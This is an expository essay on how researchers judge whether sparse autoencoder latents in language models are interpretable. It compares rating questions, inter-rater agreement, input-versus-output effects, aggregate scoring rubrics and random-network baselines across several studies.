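Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, asked raters about cases like this. They built an AI agent that labels a latent's inputs and its effects and then states how the two are connected. Two of the researchers checked its work on 40 latents without seeing the agent's scores or each other's answers. They rated how well each label fitted its side and how plausible the connection was, all on five-point scales. They also chose one of three relations:

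- *Equivalent* means that both sides express the same concept. One latent fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- *Shift* means that the concepts differ but have a clear connection. Another latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Puglia".
- *Break* means that the evidence shows no connection. A third fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

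The raters agreed closely on plausibility, with a weighted kappa of 0.841. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalizes large differences more than small ones. On the relation, the raters agreed for 28 of the 40 latents (70.0%), with a kappa of 0.576.

Those two figures imply that chance would have produced 29% agreement. Two raters who used the three relations in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used them in different proportions. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from different standards. For example, one latent fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "amended". Liu and colleagues call it a shift, but another rater could reasonably call it equivalent.

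They also estimated how common each relation is, using 215 latents with good labels for both input and output. They classified these with help from a language model and reviewed the results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 latents, using slightly different categories.

| Relation between the two sides | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
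|---|---|---|
| Same or very similar | 41% | 29.3% |
| Different but related | 46% | 63.7% |
| No clear relation | 13% | 7.0% |

In both studies, the latent's meaning and its effect on the output differed for most latents, but the two were rarely unrelated. The exact shares are uncertain because even experienced raters disagreed about the relation for 30% of latents. Both studies also left out latents that lacked a good label for either the meaning or the effect.

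Liu and colleagues may have found too few breaks. Their agent could revise a connection for up to ten rounds until a model judge accepted it, and another model read that connection before classifying the relation. A language model can connect almost any two things. For example, one latent fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which the agent explained by saying that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings.

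### What a fitting effect looks like

It would be a mistake to require a latent to promote the same concept that activates it, because a language model predicts what comes next. Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so it makes sense for the Arabic latent to promote Arabic. Many other latents can sensibly promote something different from what activates them.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example that they interpret the other way. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. They count this as a failure because they wanted a latent that would make the model write about its concept. But "school" is a natural word to predict after "primary", so the effect fits the input well. They contrast this latent with one in layer 22 that promotes "hair" and, when amplified,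 produces fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair. None of the tokens that most strongly activate the layer 22 latent are among the tokens it promotes.

Arad and colleagues gave 100 latents per layer an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most, as estimated from the weights. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Few latents scored high on both. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third had the opposite pattern.

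This doesn't show that latents with understandable inputs rarely have understandable effects. A latent that fires on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" would have an input score of zero, even though its input and its effect are both understandable. A low input score can mean that the latent's theme is unclear, or only that it promotes different words from the ones that activate it.

Bricken and colleagues' prediction test handles these cases better. A rater told only that a latent fires on "primary" could probably pick "school" from a list of random words, but one told only that a latent fires on "progress" would have no reason to pick "whilst". The rater also has to answer before learning what the latent promotes, which makes it harder to invent a connection afterwards.

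A latent with a sensible effect can fail even this test. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the model's output scores changed. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects varied most for latents associated with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the text. This is reasonable because a latent that helps the model copy should promote "apple" in one text and "river" in another. A rater who sees a single list of promoted tokens might find it meaningless, even though the latent does the same thing in every text.

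### The case for judging a latent by its inputs alone

Other researchers think a latent can be understandable even if its effect on the output isn't. Paulo and colleagues' yes-or-no tests fit this view, because a latent whose label does well on them is a readable detector regardless of how the model uses it.

A latent's activations also depend only on the layers up to the one where the autoencoder takes its input. If someone retrained only the later layers, a latent for Arabic would fire on exactly the same text as before but might have a completely different effect on the output. It would be odd to say it was no longer a latent for Arabic. Latents in early layers may also act mostly through other latents in later layers, which makes their effect hard to identify from the output tokens.

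There is evidence that detecting a concept and influencing the output are partly separate. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that some directions in a model's activity help predict whether a concept is present but have little effect on the output. Removing these directions made pushing the output toward a concept 29% more effective at the median, and reduced the accuracy of detecting the concept by only 3%.

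Defenders of this view have to accept that many latents in Heap and colleagues' random networks are interpretable too, since those latents can also have accurate labels. They can reasonably accept this, but then they can't use a label as evidence that the model learned or uses the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also distinguishes information that a model encodes from information that it uses. It found no evidence that the neurons it tested affect the model's behavior in the way GPT-4's labels would suggest. The neurons weren't good detectors either, since even for GPT-4's most confident labels, only 64% of the text that fitted the labels activated them.

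Output tests need the same caution, because an edit to a model's answers can change many latents at once and so succeed even if no single latent has an effect that fits its label. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with random, frozen parts still had latents that predicted concepts such as sentiment, because some of their tens of thousands of latents matched a concept by chance. Hoang and colleagues note that such autoencoders also did about as well as fully trained ones when researchers used them to edit a model's answers.

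## What a single verdict of "interpretable" tells the reader

A reader who learns that 70% of a model's latents are "interpretable" still needs to know what the raters saw, what they had to decide and where the researchers set the cutoff for that label.

### The same three answers to two questions

Two studies from 2024 show how easily the question can change. In April, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders, which calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues published *Jumping Ahead*, which tested JumpReLU autoencoders, a type that sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Six of the seven July authors had also worked on the April study, and *Jumping Ahead* describes its rating setup as closely following the earlier one. In both studies, raters saw latents in random order, answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No",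 and wrote a short explanation if they had one.

In the Gated study, raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. They decided whether each latent's behavior had an explanation, in particular for its highest-activating examples. In the JumpReLU study, five raters gave 405 ratings of latents from Gemma 2 9B. They saw examples from the full activation range and decided whether each latent was "mostly monosemantic".

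A "Yes" in the Gated study means the rater thought the latent could be described, mainly for its strongest activations, even if its weak activations made no sense. The description doesn't need a single theme, so "Korean text or HTTP requests" could count as an explanation. A "Yes" in the JumpReLU study means the rater found the latent coherent and, because the examples came from the full range of activations, fairly consistent across strengths. It doesn't mean the rater could label the latent, since raters wrote an explanation only where they could. Neither answer shows whether raters could predict activations on new text, because they weren't asked to.

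A careful rater could answer the two questions differently for the same latent:

| Latent | Is there an explanation, especially for the top examples? | Is it mostly monosemantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on DNA sequences at every strength | Yes | Yes |
| Fires strongly on one bridge, weakly on many other things | Yes | Depends on "mostly" |
| Fires on Korean text and HTTP requests at every strength | Arguably yes | No |
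| Has a clear theme that the rater can't name | No | Yes |

The two studies' percentages of "Yes" answers are therefore not comparable. Suppose that out of 100 latents, 50 deserve a "Yes" to both questions, 20 only to the Gated question and 10 only to the JumpReLU question. Then 70% of the latents would count as interpretable in the Gated study and 60% in the JumpReLU study. If the 20 and the 10 were swapped, the percentages would be too, so no fixed correction can convert one percentage into the other. Estimating the right correction for a set of latents requires asking raters both questions about the same latents.

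Only one person rated each latent in the Gated study, so a low percentage could come from strict raters or from poor latents. This is a problem for anyone who quotes the percentage by itself, but not a serious one for comparing two types of autoencoder, which was the purpose of the study, because each rater judged latents from both. "Maybe" also has no fixed meaning. In the Gated study it could express doubt about whether an explanation fits, and in the JumpReLU study it could express doubt about how many exceptions "mostly" allows.

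The JumpReLU paper presents its results as ratings of "feature interpretability". A reader who saw only the charts in the two papers would have no reason to suspect that the question put to raters had changed.

### The questions side by side

The table below paraphrases the questions in the main rating studies and gives the criterion that each one mostly measures.

| Study | Question | What the rater sees | Answer | Criterion |
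|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Does one rule cover at least 80% of the strongest activations? | About 20 strongly activating texts | Yes or no | Describability |
| Kissane and colleagues | Is there a clear explanation? | Top 20 examples and some weaker ones | Yes or no | Describability |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated | Is there an explanation, especially for the top examples? | The latent's page | Yes, Maybe, No | Describability |
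| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU | Is it mostly monosemantic? | Examples from the full range | Yes, Maybe, No | Coherence and consistency across strengths |
| Marks and colleagues | How interpretable is it? | Top examples and affected output tokens | 0–100 | Describability |
| He and colleagues | How clear is the pattern? | Top 20 examples | 1–5 | Coherence |
| Paulo and Belrose | Which text doesn't belong? | Four activating texts and an intruder | Right or wrong | Coherence |
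| Bricken and colleagues, human rating | How well does one interpretation fit this interval? | Examples from 11 intervals and promoted tokens | 0–14 | Consistency across strengths, mixed with others |
| Templeton and colleagues | How well does the label fit this text? | Single texts from the full range | 0–3 | Consistency across strengths |
| Bricken and colleagues, automated test | How strongly will it fire at each token? | A label and 60 short texts | 0–9 per token | Predictability |
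| Paulo and colleagues | Does it fire here? | A label and new texts | Yes or no | Predictability |
| Colin and colleagues, clicking | Where will it fire in this image? | Nine example images with heat maps, a synthetic image and a new image | A click | Predictability without a label |
| Colin and colleagues, describing | What does it represent? | The same examples, without the new image | A sentence | Describability |
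| Tian and colleagues | Can you write more texts like these? | 15 activating texts | Share of new texts that activate it | Sensitivity |
| Liu and colleagues, *From Input to Output* | How are its inputs and effects related? | Evidence about both | Equivalent, shift or break | Output effect |

Studies that use the same criterion can still disagree about a latent. If one rule fits 17 of a latent's 20 top examples, the latent passes Elhage and colleagues' test, which requires 80%, but probably fails that of Kissane and colleagues, who expected a clear pattern in all 20. A high score on one criterion can also be a poor guide to the score on another. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between label prediction and sensitivity.

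The cut-off can matter as much as the question. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as interpretable if Claude finds the intruder at least half the time, and 17 of the 141 latents (12%) pass. The study's code also uses the same answers to test whether Claude did significantly better than chance on each latent, at the usual 5% level, and 61 latents (43%) pass that test.

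At the median of 42 trials per latent, a latent passes the weaker test with 14 correct answers, an accuracy of 33%. Once lucky guesses are accounted for, this means Claude recognized the intruder in only one trial in six. With ten times as many trials, an accuracy of about 23% would be significant, so a researcher could make more latents count as "interpretable" just by running more trials. A significant result is evidence that a latent's examples have something in common, but it doesn't show that a person who reads them will usually see what it is.

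### Two latents with the same total

When researchers add up several ratings, very different latents can get the same score. Here are two ways to reach 9 on the 14-point rubric of Bricken and colleagues, who considered anything above 8 quite interpretable:

| Item | Vague latent | Inconsistent latent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 3 | 2 |
| Fit of the highlighted tokens | 5 | 2 |
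| Fit of the promoted output tokens | 0 | 2 |
| Separation between fitting and other output tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

The first column could describe a latent that fires on all kinds of nouns and promotes word fragments. The rater is sure of the interpretation and every highlighted token fits, but "nouns" is a very broad theme and doesn't explain the latent's effect on the output. The second could describe a latent that the rater associates with a particular bridge, although many of the highlighted tokens and promoted words are unrelated to it. Someone looking for a reliable noun detector might be happy with the first latent and have no use for the second, but the second would at least give a starting point to someone who wants to know what the model does when it reads about bridges.

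The total can even hide a complete failure on the criterion the rubric was meant to test. Only the item about highlighted tokens clearly changes from one activation interval to the next, because the rater forms a single interpretation of the whole latent. Suppose the rater is fully confident (3 points), the interpretation is very specific (3) and all the promoted tokens fit (3). Every interval then starts with 9 points, so one in which none of the highlighted tokens fit would still score above 8. Readers could spot this from the five separate ratings, but not from the total.

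Averages have the same weakness, including Marks and colleagues' middling ratings for random latents. For their statistical analysis, Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. An average of 1 could come from all "Maybe" answers or from an even split between "Yes" and "No". A researcher might respond to the first by giving raters more time or better examples, and to the second by keeping the latents rated "Yes" and discarding the rest.

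### Scoring the latent and the label separately

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label latents directly from their patterns, without reading any examples. They needed reliable labels to train it on, but did not know how many of Neuronpedia's many labels to trust. This gave them a practical reason to tell bad labels from unclear latents.

In a hand check of 200 random latents from Gemma 3 27B, 155 had top examples with no sufficiently coherent pattern. The other 45 were coherent, but Neuronpedia's label was accurate for only 23 of them. With a single verdict, the result would have been that 11.5% of the latents had a good label. The separate counts show that better labels alone could raise this to at most 22.5%, because most of the failures were latents without a coherent pattern.

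That is much worse than in *Llama Scope*, where a manual check by He and colleagues suggested that only about 10% of latents made no sense. The two teams studied different models and autoencoders, but they may also have had different standards. Meng and colleagues describe the failed latents' examples as semantically heterogeneous, which could include latents whose examples share a form rather than a meaning. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a latent that fires at the start of words such as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". These words have unrelated meanings, but a rater who looked at the spelling would easily see the pattern.

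To sort the remaining labels automatically, Meng and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-30B, read each label with up to 12 of the latent's top examples. The model rater gives three kinds of score:

- *Consistency*, from 1 to 5, measures whether the strongest tokens have the same meaning or role in all the examples. The instructions for the first round tell the rater to ignore the label.
- *Specificity*, from 1 to 5, measures whether the label gives one precise account of the pattern.
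- *Matches* are yes-or-no judgments of whether the label fits each example.

A label qualifies for training only if it scores at least 4 for both consistency and specificity and matches at least 87.5% of the examples. Each requirement applies separately, so a 5 for consistency can't make up for a 3 for specificity, as it could if the scores were added together.

The combination of scores helps show whether the problem is in the label or the feature. A latent that always fires on the word "stop" but has the label "words" should get high consistency and low specificity, which suggests writing a better label. If its label were "traffic lights", consistency and specificity could both be high, but few examples would match the label. A neuron that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, with a label that mentions both, could match every example and still get low consistency, which rewording the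 label would not fix.

The three scores aren't completely separate. Under the instructions, the rater also gives low specificity scores to labels that combine unrelated meanings, so the Korean and HTTP neuron loses points twice for the same fault. The rater sees only top examples, so a latent can get full marks on all three scores even if its weak activations are meaningless. Meng and colleagues checked 50 of the labels that qualified and found them generally good, but they didn't report a similar check of the rejected ones.

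### Whether the model learned it

Hardly any of these tests measure whether the model has learned the concept in the label, though readers often take "interpretable" to mean that it has. Heap and colleagues' results count against this assumption, because the latents of random networks, which had learned nothing, often scored about as well as those of trained networks.

The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues used some as they were before training, and in others replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

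Some latents from random networks are very easy to interpret. One, from an untrained network, has the word "trainers" in all three of its published top examples, which are about tennis club staff, medical simulators and running shoes. Another fires on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and a sentence about Christian leaders. If these latents behave the same way on other text, they are coherent, describable, predictable and consistent across activation strengths, even though the networks have learned nothing about shoes or religion.

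Heap and colleagues suggest that such latents are possible because text already has a sparse structure, and random networks may preserve it. Suppose that z is a list of the few things present in the input, such as which token it is, and that the columns of a matrix D give each thing its own pattern. The input to a layer is then x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

Each thing now has a different pattern, but z is the same, so an autoencoder may still recover z. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks sometimes made their inputs easier to reconstruct from a few active latents. They leave open whether preserving the structure or adding to it matters more in language models.

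### Why an earlier check came out differently

Bricken and colleagues saw a clearer difference when they compared their trained one-layer model with a version whose weights had the same values but were shuffled. In the shuffled model, apart from latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" or "nature", they could not find interpretations that made much sense.

Single-token latents may also account for much of the similarity in Heap and colleagues' scores. A latent can get a high fuzzing score by responding to a single token, so a network's average can be high even if its other latents are meaningless. If 80% of a random network's latents scored 0.95 and the others scored 0.5, the average would be 0.86. A trained network whose latents all scored 0.86 would have the same average, even if many of them responded to complicated ideas.

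The size of the model probably explains part of the difference. Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also distinguished the trained and random versions of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which fits the wider gap they found for small models. Their larger models also had larger autoencoders, which have more room for a separate latent for each word. But autoencoder size can't be the whole explanation, since autoencoders on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions got similar scores.

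The location of the autoencoder may matter too. Heap and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream, where each layer adds to what is already there, so information about the current token can pass through a random network largely intact. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a layer of neurons, where shuffled weights have mixed that information and the layer has set negative values to zero. Neither study tested both locations, so this explanation is a guess.

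Heap and colleagues did find a measure on which trained and random networks differ. For each latent, they calculated the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token in its top examples, and combined the shares into an entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from early layers to later ones, as we would expect if later layers respond to more abstract things. Entropy was generally lower in the random networks.

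A latent that fires on random tokens has high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't proof of learning. Heap and colleagues' control networks, in which the same word produced a different input every time, had consistently high entropy and low fuzzing scores. Latents with both high entropy and an accurate label are better evidence of learning, and Heap and colleagues saw these mainly in the trained model. Latents with low entropy can also reflect learning. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger autoencoders has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. All of them would have an entropy near 0, even though distinguishing mathematical text from other text, for example, takes more than recognizing a word.

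### Random autoencoders and matching latents

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the autoencoder, to test whether the autoencoder's training found anything that arbitrary patterns would have missed. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini Flash label latents and predict their activations. The predictions were markedly worse for an autoencoder with random weights than for trained ones, but their average correlation with the true activations was still clearly above zero. One reason may be that Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the labels, although it could no longer see the activations.

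*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much smaller gap. It tests autoencoders in which some parts were fixed at random values, or kept close to them, and the rest were trained. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

An autoencoder with partly random patterns can learn more than that description might suggest. In one version, each latent's pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The patterns for Gemma 2 2B consist of 2,304 numbers, and two random patterns of that length typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. But a pattern that stays within the limit can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even when the patterns are fixed, the autoencoder can learn when each latent fires,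 which is what a label-based test measures. The result is good evidence against treating a high score as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own patterns, but it doesn't show that the latents are arbitrary.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each latent. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the latents are not accidents of one training run. It doesn't show that the models learned them, because two random networks could easily both have latents for the word "trainers" that match almost perfectly.

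Distinctions that a network could make only by using context are more informative. A latent that fires on "Christian" in sentences about religion, but not in the name of a Danish author, would be much stronger evidence of learning than one that fires on both. Researchers could test for this by collecting sentences that use a word in two different senses and comparing the trained network's latents on them with a random network's.
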